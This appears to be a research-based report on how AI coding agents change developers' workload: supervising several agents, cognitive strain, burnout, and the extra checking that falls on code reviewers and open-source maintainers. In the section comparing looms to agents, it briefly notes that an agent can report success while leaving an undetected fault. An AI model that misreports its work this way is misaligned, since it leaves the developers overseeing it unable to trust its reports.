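The amount of work matters most, and it was fixed only in Sweden. But for work to get lighter, the number of workers also has to hold steady. When demand for southern cloth was falling in the 1920s, the owners responded by having fewer weavers mind the same looms. Similarly, if a team has 100 changes to make and agents halve the time for each, the team can go home early, or the company can lay off half of it and keep the rest as busy as before.

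Control over the pace of work also matters, though people don't always use it to rest. Housewives washed more sheets without being ordered to, because they chose a higher standard or felt that neighbours and advertisers expected one. Someone who sets their own standard can lower it during a bad week, but a call-centre worker can't slow the calls. Developers have been somewhere in between. Many can organise their own day, but output targets and the ratchet effect can take that choice away.

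Who keeps the gain affects whether a harder hour of work is worth it and whether a worker can afford to work fewer hours, though it doesn't directly change how tiring each hour is. The weaver who agreed to tend 55 looms for half the savings got a much better deal than Charles Putnam. For a developer, the equivalent might be a raise or a four-day week in return for higher output.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

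Demand for software looks more like demand for laundry than demand for breast screening, because there's no natural point at which a product has enough features. But some software work has a fixed size, such as moving 200 services from one database to another before a licence expires. Agents are more likely to lighten that kind of work, provided the company doesn't bring the deadline forward.

The looms illustrate well how attention limits the number of machines one person can mind, but minding agents takes a different kind of attention. A weaver can easily see that a loom has stopped and, after mending the thread, that it's mended. An agent can finish, report success and leave a fault that no one finds for months, so a developer who checks an agent only when it stops may miss the failures that matter most. Each loom also wove the same cloth all day, while three agents may be working on three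 unrelated problems, so switching between them takes more thought than walking from one loom to the next.

Weavers also had time to master their machines. One Lowell mill used the same looms from the 1830s until 1867. Coding agents change every few months, so the habits a developer learns could stop working or no longer be needed. If agents come to run for longer and need less checking, each one will be easier to supervise. But by the loom formula, a developer could then supervise more agents, and employers may want developers to do so.

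Weavers also had no more work to do on cloth once it was sold, but code has to be maintained, so a developer who doubles their output this year may also be adding to next year's work. Extra software is more like a bigger house, which needs more cleaning every week.

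## Is supervising an agent more tiring than writing the code?

Supervising an agent is probably more tiring than writing the code for some developers, especially those who run several agents at once, but more developers say that agents make their work mentally easier. Experiences can differ because agents take over a lot of frustrating work but also add decisions and checking. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by having developers supervise an agent one day and write similar code by hand another, then comparing how tired they were each evening.

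### What automation left for people to do

Concern about the strain of supervising machines long predates coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the work of people who monitored automated industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often saw these operators as unreliable, so they automated whatever they could. The operators had to watch the machine and do the tasks that nobody had worked out how to automate.

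When the automatic system failed, the operator had to take over, but someone who had once run a plant by hand could become a beginner again after watching a machine run it for long enough. A failure usually meant something unusual had happened, so the operator needed more skill than normal. Operators also needed to know what the plant had been doing, and an emergency left no time to find out. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

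Watching was also hard, because even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Computers also made some decisions too fast for anyone to check them one by one, so the operator could only judge whether the results looked acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of job "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, the operators switched to manual control at night unless managers were present.

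Automation could add work. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. Taking away the easy parts of a job could also make the difficult parts harder.

When an agent gets stuck after an hour, the developer has to work out why each part of the code is there before fixing it, which they would already know if they had written the feature line by line. If agents make all the simple edits, the developer's day consists mostly of design decisions, strange bugs and judging the agent's code. Simple edits can be dull, but they may also have given developers a rest between hard problems.

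However, unlike a plant operator, who has to make decisions while the plant is running, a developer can usually leave a pull request until the morning. The half-hour limit also applies to watching for rare events, but many agents produce something to look at within about a minute, and developers complain more about having too much to attend to than too little. The limit may become more relevant as agents get more reliable, because developers will have to read more correct code for each fault they find.

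### Deciding in advance and judging afterwards

Directing an agent and checking its work take effort that a developer writing by hand can avoid or spread out.

A developer writing a booking form can wait until they reach the date field to decide how to handle a date in the past. If they delegate the form to an agent, they have to think of this in advance, answer the agent's question about it, or notice later that the agent made the choice for them. To check the result, they then have to work out from the code why it does what it does, which is usually harder than remembering their own reasons.

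*Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) attributes the strain of supervising an agent to making more small decisions per task, switching often between prompting and reviewing, and comparing alternatives that may all look correct. When the first answer isn't good enough, the developer repeats this work with every new prompt.

Agents write much faster than people read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a measured speed of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents, compared with about five for an adult reading ordinary prose. In one minute, an agent can write what would take six to nine minutes to read. Developers don't need to read most of this output, but they have to decide which parts to skip.

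Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 agent users, and 72% said agents reduced the mental effort their tasks required, although many of the same people found supervision very demanding.

### Keeping track of several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at a Microsoft research organisation who regularly ran several agents at once. Half of them were doctoral students on internships. They most commonly ran three sessions at a time, and work with parallel agents made up about 45% of their coding.

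The developers mostly started a second agent because they didn't want to wait for the first. One recalled the old joke that programmers get a break while their code compiles. With five or six sessions open, this developer was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", and the job felt like full-time coding again. The developers had filled the pauses in their day with work, as had people at the company in the Berkeley field study.

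All 14 participants described coordinating and monitoring the agents as a burden. One said that switching between different features would leave your brain "fried quickly". The same participant found that reconciling agents' changes to overlapping code took longer than doing the tasks one after the other would have. Another would concentrate on one window and then be unable to remember, or even find, what they had asked for in an earlier one. Participants most often missed agents' questions and errors, so an agent could be left waiting for an answer while its supervisor was busy elsewhere.

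The time it takes to get back into a task reduces the number of agents one person can supervise. In the previous section's example, a developer could keep five agents going by giving each one five minutes of attention after every 20-minute run. If the developer also needs two minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing, the limit falls to just under four.

Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that helped developers plan which tasks could run side by side and showed which agent needed attention. They tested it with 16 developers, who did short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, participants completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and reported less switching and less effort tracking the agents. But they didn't feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

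With the dashboard, participants also supervised one more agent at their busiest moment. They seem to have used some of the relief to take on more work, much as the Lowell weavers each got an extra loom. The test was too short to show whether the dashboard would leave them more or less tired after a full day.

### Measuring load with a vibration

People can misjudge how hard they are working, so some researchers measure mental load from behaviour. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), White, Rose and colleagues used an existing method for studying distracted drivers. A small motor on the participant's shoulder or arm vibrates every three to five seconds, and the participant presses a button worn on the thumb as soon as they feel it. Because attention is limited, a more demanding main task leaves less of it for noticing the vibration, and the response tends to come later.

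Twenty computer science students each read six short Java programs, three with Google's Gemini chatbot available on a second screen and three without. The researchers balanced which programs came with AI and randomised the order. After reading each program, the students answered four questions about it without AI, then rated their workload. The code stayed visible while they answered, but a time limit discouraged them from starting again.

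Students reacted 11.2% more slowly overall when they had the chatbot. The slowdown was 12.7% while they read and 6.9% during the quiz that followed, when nobody had AI. Their ratings of their own workload didn't differ significantly, and neither did their quiz scores, which averaged 3.22 out of 4 after reading with AI and 3.23 after reading without it.

Typing prompts could have physically slowed the button presses, so the researchers removed the periods when students were typing. Including those periods would have raised the estimate to 13.5%. Students also responded to slightly fewer vibrations with AI, 93% instead of 97%.

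White and colleagues think AI gave students a second task, because they had to ask questions, read the answers and compare them with the code while still working to understand the program. The chatbot was gone by the quiz, so the slower reactions there suggest another cause. The researchers think students who had used it understood the program less well and had to work harder to answer. About a quarter of them had read the chatbot's explanations instead of the code. The students who had used AI may also have still been tired from the reading phase.

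The result may not apply to professional developers. The participants were students, half of whom rarely or never used language models. The longest programs had about 70 lines, and the chatbot was on a separate screen, so participants had to look back and forth to use it. Java experience made no detectable difference to the effect, but with 20 people the study could have detected only a large difference.

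The programs were also easy enough that students got full marks on about half of them, which left AI little room to help. On a program that would take an hour to understand, an explanation might save more effort than it takes to read. Extra load can also be a sign that someone is paying closer attention, which isn't always bad. An 11% slower reaction doesn't mean the work was 11% more tiring.

A bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment wrote any code. The experiment compared reading with a chatbot to reading without one, so it is relevant to the checking part of supervision but can't show whether reading an agent's code is more tiring than writing the code yourself.

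It's also too early to conclude that the students didn't notice the extra work. Twenty people is a small sample for detecting a difference in ratings. The main questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, covers mental and physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration, and the researchers averaged all six ratings. If AI made the reading more mentally demanding but less frustrating, the average could stay the same.

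### Less frustration, similar mental demand

A larger study that used the same questionnaire had a similar result. In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 76 participants, most of them recruited from university courses, 25 minutes for a programming task, either in Python with GitHub's API or in Java with a database. Participants who had AI could use any assistant, and most chose ChatGPT.

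| Average rating (higher means more) | With AI (62 people) | Without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| Effort | 3.63 | 4.14 |
| Time pressure | 4.98 | 5.64 |
| Frustration | 3.82 | 5.21 |
| Success at the task | 4.11 | 1.86 |

The AI group felt much less frustrated and less rushed, and reported slightly less effort but slightly more mental demand. The group without AI had only 14 people, so the small differences in effort and mental demand could easily be chance. The difference in frustration is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The AI group's emotions were also steadier during the task, though some members said in interviews that they felt guilty about relying on AI.

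But the researchers didn't assign people to groups at random. They put participants who had never or rarely used AI for programming in the group without it, so the groups may have differed in other ways too. The task was also very hard to finish by hand in 25 minutes. About half of the AI group got through all the steps, usually with mistakes, and nobody in the other group did. People who run out of time will probably be frustrated whatever tools they have, so the benefit could be smaller for an experienced developer who would have finished either way.

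Participants with AI also spent more of the session evaluating suggestions and running code, and less of it reading. The work might have been more mentally demanding if they had read the AI's code more closely.

### Harder work, or harder tasks?

Professional developers at the software company SAP also rated their work with AI as more demanding, but they may have used AI on harder tasks. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) analysed four ordinary working days of 21 developers in California in spring 2025. The developers wrote down each task and whether they had used generative AI, and rated how mentally demanding the task was on a seven-point scale. They also wore wristbands that recorded heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature.

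Tasks with AI scored about one point higher, after the researchers adjusted for the task's length, its main type (development, collaboration or something else) and how each person tended to use the scale. For comparison, a task had to last well over two hours longer to score one point higher. An earlier paper on the same study, Brandebusemeyer's *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (2025), found that developers felt both more productive and under more load when they worked with AI.

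Of the wristbands' eleven physical measures, only variation in skin temperature helped to predict the developers' ratings, and only slightly. Movement, room temperature and mood all affect these signals, so researchers can't yet use them to check whether the ratings were right.

The adjustment for task type was rough, since fixing a typo and tracking down a fault that appears once a week both count as development. Suppose a developer would rate a hard task 6 by hand and 5 with AI, and an easy task 3 by hand. If they use AI only for the hard task, it scores two points higher than the easy one, even though AI made it one point easier. The researchers had also encouraged participants to use AI for at least an hour a day, which may have led them to sometimes use it where it didn't help.

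This could explain an apparent contradiction in the same study. The developers rated their AI tasks as more demanding, but tended to agree that working with AI takes less mental effort than working without it. They may have been comparing a hard task done with AI to the same task done by hand. Brandebusemeyer and colleagues suggest that general opinions may instead depend heavily on a few recent or memorable experiences. In controlled sessions with set tasks, GitHub Copilot reduced the workload the developers felt, provided they used it in a way that suited the task.

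### How many developers feel the strain

In the JetBrains survey described in the first section, more technical agent users reported a lower cognitive load (51%) than a higher one (31%). These ratings were almost unrelated to hours saved, whereas Agarwal and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between hours saved and ratings of overall productivity. An employer who asks only about time saved will therefore learn something about how productive developers feel but almost nothing about their cognitive load.

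JetBrains staff used agents by choice and had no usage targets. The balance could be worse at companies that push people to use agents for everything, because developers there can't do the tasks that don't suit agents themselves.

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, reports on a broader survey about a more severe kind of strain. The survey, conducted for the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), covered 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. The answers are all self-reported, and BCG has an interest in the subject because it advises companies on introducing AI.

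Of those who used AI, 14% said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). Some described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or headaches. The share reporting this fatigue was 18% in software engineering, 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

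These shares are lower than the 31% at JetBrains, but the questions were different. A developer's work can become more demanding without exceeding what they can cope with. The BCG question also covers any time in the past, so someone who was exhausted for one afternoon counts the same as someone who is exhausted every day. And it relies on respondents to judge whether AI caused their fatigue.

Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, contrasts heavy oversight, such as reading and interpreting a language model's text, with leaving an agent to complete administrative tasks. This fits the idea that judging output is the tiring part. However, people who oversee a lot of AI may have had more demanding jobs before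 they started using it.

Where AI had taken over routine or repetitive tasks, workers reported less burnout, though not necessarily less mental fatigue. The researchers explain that burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional exhaustion, while brain fry comes from overloading attention and working memory. In UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business*, co-author Gabriella Kellerman warns that a company looking only for signs of burnout will miss brain fry. A developer could be happier because an agent has taken over the tedious work, yet still be unable to think clearly by late afternoon.

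### Burnout among developers

There is less evidence on whether the strain builds up over months. Feng, Afroz and Sarma (2025), in *From Gains to Strains*, surveyed 442 developers, mostly men and mostly with at least six years' experience. They asked about job demands (workload and pressure to use AI), job resources (control over one's work, and time and training to learn AI), attitudes to AI, and burnout. The relationships they found amount to:

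burnout = 0.40 × demands − 0.36 × resources − 0.25 × positive view of AI + other influences

Each variable is measured in standard deviations, which describe how far people typically differ from the average. A developer with demands one standard deviation above average would score 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout than someone with average demands, the same resources and the same view of AI. Together, demands, resources and views of AI accounted for about 40% of the differences in burnout. Workload mattered more than pressure to use AI, and control over one's work mattered more than training.

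Feng and colleagues conclude that adopting AI increases burnout by increasing job demands. Their model doesn't establish this, because it doesn't include how much each person used AI. The workload questions included "My job requires me to work harder", and a developer on an understaffed team could agree without ever using an agent. One burnout question was about whether the workload was manageable, so part of the link between workload and burnout comes from overlap in the questions. People who are already burnt out may also view both their workload and AI more negatively.

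The comments are more specific to AI. One developer wrote, "I feel like my brain is working at 100mph", and compared this to driving a car much faster than its engine was built for. Others said they could still work as before and use AI only where it helped. That fits the finding that developers with more control over their work were less burnt out.

A study that measured the same developers' burnout before and after they took up agents would be much more informative, but none seems to exist. Guizani and Subasinghage (2026) argue in *At What Cost?* that researchers still know little about how AI affects developers' well-being, partly because they usually judge new tools by output. The closest study is a longitudinal questionnaire by Vella and Blincoe, which Brandebusemeyer and colleagues describe. Developers generally thought AI assistants were good for their cognitive load, but they also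 reported putting more effort into directing, reviewing and correcting AI output. The study relied on developers' own impressions and didn't test whether they were more tired.

### Will the strain pass?

The strain may come partly from inexperience. Many participants in these studies were fairly new to working with AI, and most of the SAP developers had used it for a year or less. For comparison, weavers at Lowell took about a year and a half to run three looms at full speed. In the BCG survey, workers whose managers gave them training and support reported less brain fry. The people Long and colleagues interviewed had developed habits that helped, such as keeping a written log for each task and dividing work so that two agents never edited the same file.

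But ten of those 14 interviewees had run agents in parallel more than 30 times, and all 14 still found it a burden. The BCG researchers also told Axios that brain fry was a particular risk for early adopters and people who seemed to be high performers. If the strain came mainly from inexperience, these people should have been among the least affected. However, they probably also used AI most intensively, so practice may have made each agent easier to supervise while the number of agents made the whole job harder.

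Some parts of supervision will probably get easier, because developers can learn to describe tasks well and a dashboard can track what each agent is doing. Judging unfamiliar code is harder to get used to, because developers have to understand each change afresh. More reliable agents would reduce the need for this, but only if developers can tell when it's safe to skip it.

Judging code could even become harder if Bainbridge's argument about automated plants also applies to software. In 1983, the people who monitored these plants had mostly learned by running them by hand, and there was already concern that later generations would lack those skills. Today's experienced developers learned to judge code by writing a lot of it. Someone who supervises agents from their first job may find an unusual fault much more tiring to track down.

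Developers could also be just as tired in two years if they respond to easier supervision by running more agents, as they did with the dashboard. To find out how much of the fatigue comes from learning and how much from supervision itself, researchers would have to follow the same developers for months while keeping the number of agents and the difficulty of the work about the same.

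## How much extra checking falls on reviewers and maintainers?

Agents have probably given reviewers more to check, and experienced developers seem to do most of the extra checking. It's hard to say how many hours this takes, because most of the evidence is pull request counts and reviewers' own accounts. Nobody seems to have timed the same reviewers before and after their colleagues started using agents.

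### How one person's saving becomes another's cost

In the first section's example, a developer who used an agent to complete twice as many tasks worked a third fewer hours, but the colleague who checked all the code worked three times as many.

The time it took to write code used to limit how much reviewers received. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* that a plausible contribution once took knowledge of the project and sustained effort. Agents let people produce one with much less of both, but someone still has to read it.

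Developers may also understand an agent's change less well than one they wrote by hand. A developer who accepted a function without reading it closely may have to guess why it ignores empty orders, for example, so the reviewer could be the first person to work out what the code does.

### What reviewers at one company report

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on reviewers. It studied one large multinational software company where developers had wide access to AI. The researchers interviewed 24 developers, most chosen because they reviewed unusually large amounts of code. They then emailed a survey to 28,130 people who had recently commented on a code change, and analysed 2,590 responses from July and August 2026.

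Respondents who had worked as developers before AI-written code became common compared their reviewing now with their reviewing then. The remaining respondents in each row of the table saw no change.

| Compared with before AI-written code | More, or harder | Less, or easier |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty keeping up with reviews | 56% | 22% |
| Pull requests that were too large | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
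| Reviews less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Authors who couldn't explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Code that was subtly incorrect | 40% | 26% |
| Pull requests without evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| Revisions that didn't address the reviewer's comments | 24% | 31% |
| Descriptions that lacked needed context | 20% | 47% |

Most respondents also said that review drained them more than before (56% agreed, 24% disagreed). Most also said they had less patience and focus for it (53% agreed, 19% disagreed).

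Some problems that careless use of agents might cause had not got worse. Missing tests were no more common, pull request authors disregarded comments less often, and descriptions had improved. Agents readily write tests and descriptions, so more pull requests may now include them. But some interviewees said that AI-written tests could be meaningless and that descriptions often left out why the author had made the change. Reviewers then have to judge whether a test is useful, which takes longer than noticing that it is missing.

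One interviewee used to save time by reviewing a reliable colleague's work less rigorously, but now checks every pull request as closely as an intern's because it's unclear how much of the code the author has checked. Another described asking authors about a choice and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". A third ended up coaching an author's agent through review comments, which the author merely passed on.

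The table shows how many people noticed a change, not how large it was. Almost half said that authors were more often unable to explain their code, but only 24% of respondents ran into this at least half the time. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

The answers also rely on people's memories of how reviewing used to feel, and only about 240 to 320 people answered most of the comparison questions. The response rate was 9%, or 6% counting only people who finished the survey. Developers who were struggling with reviews may have been keener to respond, or too busy to respond. A moderate bias in either direction probably wouldn't erase the large gaps, such as 60% against 13%, but it might erase the smaller ones.

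Interviewees said code authors repeated more mistakes, disregarded more comments and showed less respect for reviewers' time, while the survey found a slight improvement on all three. Newman and colleagues suggest that people with the heaviest review loads may run into these problems more often. If so, an average across all developers understates the problems for the busiest reviewers.

Both the amount and the kind of reviewing have changed. Most respondents (71%) said they now focus more on higher-level matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. That could be a relief if software catches the small errors. But 56% also said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem, which someone should ideally have settled before any code was written.

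### From more code to shallower reading

At the company with the doubling target, the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, and reviewers commented on a smaller share of them. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how this can happen. They used language models to label the claims in a random sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads from 2025 and 2026, then built a causal model from those claims largely by hand.

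The model starts with agents producing code faster than a team can add reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours a week for 16 pull requests, or half an hour each. If 32 arrive, the reviewer can give each one 15 minutes or spend 16 hours on review. Spending less time on each one makes the review shallower. Working longer can eventually have the same effect, because many developers would rather write code than review it. As reviewing fills their week, they lose the motivation to do it well and start to skim.

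AI-written code tends to look clean and professional, which can lower a reviewer's guard. A sceptical reviewer can compensate by reading every line, but this takes longer. The code also often comes without an explanation of why it was written that way, so the reviewer has to work that out.

The model also includes a feedback loop. People learn a codebase partly by reviewing changes to it, so if they skim this month's changes, they understand less of the code next month and find each new change harder to judge.

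This theory of why review gets worse is based on what people argue online. Enthusiasts and companies selling review tools write much of that material, and AI may have written some of it. The researchers present the theory as something to test.

Newman and colleagues' survey fits the first part of the chain, since respondents reported more difficulty keeping up, less thorough reviews and less patience. It gives little support to the loop, because 43% agreed that review had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the codebase and 38% disagreed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

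Public data from GitHub also show that more code doesn't always mean less review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that in mid-2025, developers merged over half of agent-written pull requests without human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written pull requests. Developers may have become warier of agents' code, which would have added to reviewers' workload on top of the growing volume.

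How much of that load falls on colleagues depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as the author or as a reviewer. In earlier research that the paper cites, that developer was the only person who examined the changes in 40% of agent-written pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written ones was about 22%. Many of the agent-written changes therefore had no independent review and took none of colleagues' time if the developer counts as the author, but there was plenty of human review if the developer counts as a reviewer.

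### Experienced maintainers in open source

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, and a small group of maintainers decides what to accept. Many are volunteers, so they can't ask an employer for more reviewers.

In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) found signs of a shift towards reviewing in data from well before agents existed. They studied Microsoft's open-source projects from July 2020 to July 2022, a year either side of the first limited release of GitHub Copilot. That version officially supported five programming languages, so they compared people who worked in those languages with those who worked in others.

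The most active quarter of contributors reviewed 6.5% more pull requests after the release and made 19% fewer commits. The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and opened 17.7% more pull requests. Contributions also needed slightly more rework before maintainers accepted them. The researchers conclude that newcomers' gains were partly offset by losses among experienced contributors, who had to check the extra code.

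Extra reviewing probably doesn't explain most of the drop in commits. The researchers estimate that each core contributor did about ten more reviews a year and made 164 fewer commits. These contributors had averaged 976 commits a year, so 164 is about two months' worth, and each extra review would have to take about a week to account for the drop. Some of the drop may have occurred because people selected for being unusually busy tend to slow down afterwards, though the comparison with other languages should remove some of that effect. The researchers also couldn't see who was using Copilot, and in their main model the rise in reviewing by core contributors only just passed a lenient statistical test.

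More recent studies cover agents directly. *Novice Developers Produce Larger Review Overhead for Project Maintainers while Vibe Coding* (Asdaque, Haider and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-assisted pull requests from less and more experienced developers. The less experienced group's pull requests drew 4.5 times as many review comments, stayed open about five times as long and had a 31% lower acceptance rate. Novices' code probably needed more comments before agents too, so the study can't show how much agents widened the gap. But if agents let novices submit more, each extra submission needs an unusually large amount of checking.

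Core developers also seem to put more into each review. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found that they typically left 3.6 comments on an agent-written pull request, compared with 2.0 from occasional contributors. Handing the reading to software doesn't necessarily reduce the total, either. When projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, review of human-written changes sped up, but maintainers' workload rose because more changes arrived, according to Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*

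### Unwanted submissions

Maintainers also receive "AI slop", unsolicited, low-quality contributions generated by AI. In January 2026, cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people for reporting security flaws. Its maintainers had once needed to read about six reports to find each valid one, but by the end they had to read 20 to 30.

Afroz and colleagues looked for a wider pattern in more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 popular projects. They used earlier trends to forecast activity in 2025, then compared the forecast with what happened. Projects received more pull requests than forecast and accepted a smaller share of them. For people who contributed only once, the acceptance rate was 18% below the forecast. If the forecast was 50%, the actual rate would be about 41%.

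In this kind of forecast, every departure from the old trend counts as an effect of AI, although other things changed in 2025 too. Maintainers quoted in the paper blame a difficult job market, which gives people a reason to pad their GitHub profiles. AI makes padding easier, so the two causes probably work together.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as slop. It found 1,786 in only 76 projects, and two of those projects accounted for 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 342 in May 2026, then stayed close to that level through July.

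This count misses most pull requests that maintainers close without a label, and some of the rise may come from more projects starting to use such labels. The problem seems very uneven, since half of the affected projects had fewer than five marked pull requests while one had 454. Each one also seems to take fairly little effort to reject. The typical marked pull request changed 37 lines, drew one comment and was closed within three days.

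Pull requests that look worth reading are harder to deal with. Only 14% of people who submitted marked pull requests disclosed that they had used AI, so maintainers often had to work that out for themselves. Of the AI policies described in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, but 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

Slop can also spoil a part of reviewing that maintainers liked, which was teaching beginners. A beginner's mistakes used to show what they had misunderstood, so correcting those mistakes helped them learn. Afroz and colleagues quote one mentor who now feels like they are "doing free work for robots to validate their code".

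### How much of the extra code gets released

If checking holds up the work, developers should write far more code but release only a little more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this pattern among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed over the next 30 weeks.

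Published summaries of the study give different figures, though both sets match the paper. MIT Sloan reports 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, while LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741% more code and 20% more releases. MIT Sloan counts commits and combines three generations of tools, while LeadDev counts lines of code and covers only interactive agents, which work while a developer supervises them.

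| Increase after adoption | Code completion | Interactive agents | Background agents | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

"Projects worked on" is the number of code repositories a developer contributed to in a week, so the 50% increase doesn't mean that developers finished 50% more projects. A release is a packaged version of the software with its own version number.

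The combined figures match the sum of the three separate estimates, which come largely from different developers. Those who used code completion, for example, adopted it in 2022. So the study didn't follow one group whose commits rose by 180%.

The percentages also give a lot of weight to people who wrote little code before. With interactive agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. That was roughly one extra commit a week for the least active, who had averaged 0.4, and roughly 13 for the most active, who had averaged about 21.

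Review is only one possible reason why releases increased less than lines of code. Agents tend to write longer code, which inflates the number of lines. A team that releases once a month may put more features into each release instead of releasing more often. Demirer and colleagues also had data only on public projects, and could measure releases only for the minority of developers who had made one shortly before adopting the tool. The drop from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases is more relevant to reviewers than the drop from 741% more lines, because it doesn't depend on how verbose the code is.

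### Why a slow human stage limits the whole

Suppose a team writes 20 pull requests a week and its reviewers can read 25 carefully. Agents raise the number written to 50. If the reviewers keep their standards and hours, the team can merge only 25, so output rises by 25% even though the number of pull requests written rises by 150%. The other 25 join the queue every week. To clear the queue, reviewers have to work longer or read less carefully, or authors have to submit fewer pull requests.

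Demirer and colleagues describe a softer version of this limit. They treat software production as a series of stages, each of which combines the output of the stage before with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output is multiplied by:

(θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage's output responds to the input it receives, and σ is how easily extra input can replace human effort. At σ = 0, extra input is useless without matching effort. The researchers estimated θ at about 0.75 and σ at about 0.25 from the code-completion results, which makes ρ equal to −3.

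With those values, doubling the input raises the next stage's output by about 43%. Multiplying the input by ten raises output by 59%, and unlimited input raises it no further. The stage after that gains at most 32%. A faster agent therefore helps very little once the people at the next stage limit output.

The exact numbers matter less than the pattern, because the researchers fitted two values to five data points and assumed that those values were the same at every stage. The formula also holds human effort fixed, whereas developers who save time writing code can spend some of it reviewing, which gets more software released but reduces their overall saving. Agents that do more of the later work would also loosen the limit. Background agents already increase the number of pull requests by more than their effect on commits would predict, because they open pull requests themselves.

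Some of the extra checking may also go into software that hardly anyone uses. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months didn't rise.

### Who gains and who loses

Less experienced developers probably gain the most when writing code, because agents help them change code they couldn't have changed before. Someone else usually has to decide whether the change is safe. That tends to be a senior developer, because judging a change takes knowledge of the rest of the system. Similarly, at the company in the Berkeley field study, engineers ended up correcting code from designers and product managers.

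Senior developers can gain a lot from agents too, since the most active developers in Demirer and colleagues' data added the most commits, but the gain depends on how they divide their time. A senior engineer who mostly builds features may save a lot of time overall, while one who reviews for three teams may save an hour on their own code and spend several more reviewing other people's. Extra review may partly explain why the share working longer hours rose most among engineers at staff level and above in the LeadDev survey described earlier, though that survey didn't cover review.

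Employers may not notice the extra time spent on review. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described needing to merge three pull requests a week. By a measure like that, an engineer who spends a day finding a serious fault in a colleague's change looks less productive than the colleague.

Junior developers may also learn less from code review. In the same survey, 62% of respondents agreed that reviewing felt less like a chance to mentor the author, and 19% disagreed. One interviewee described being "just a pass through" to the author's language model. A junior developer who forwards review comments to an agent can finish the change sooner, but may not learn enough from them to review other people's code later.

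## How carefully do busy developers check what agents do?

Developers often check their agents' actions only lightly. In one survey, 64% of agent users said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, and in a separate test, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. The evidence on how carefully people read agents' code is less direct, but older research suggests that reviewers miss more when they read quickly or have other things to watch. Light checking is sometimes reasonable, because most of what agents do is harmless and reading all of it would take much of the time agents save.

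### Reading speed and missed defects

Reviewers who read code slowly tend to catch more of its defects. In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) examined two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and log their time and the defects they find. Review speed still mattered after the researchers adjusted for differences in ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half of the defects.

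At that pace, a 61-line change takes about 18 minutes to read, and many defects can still get through. These developers were also reviewing programs they had written themselves, so someone reading an agent's unfamiliar code may need to go more slowly to catch as many defects.

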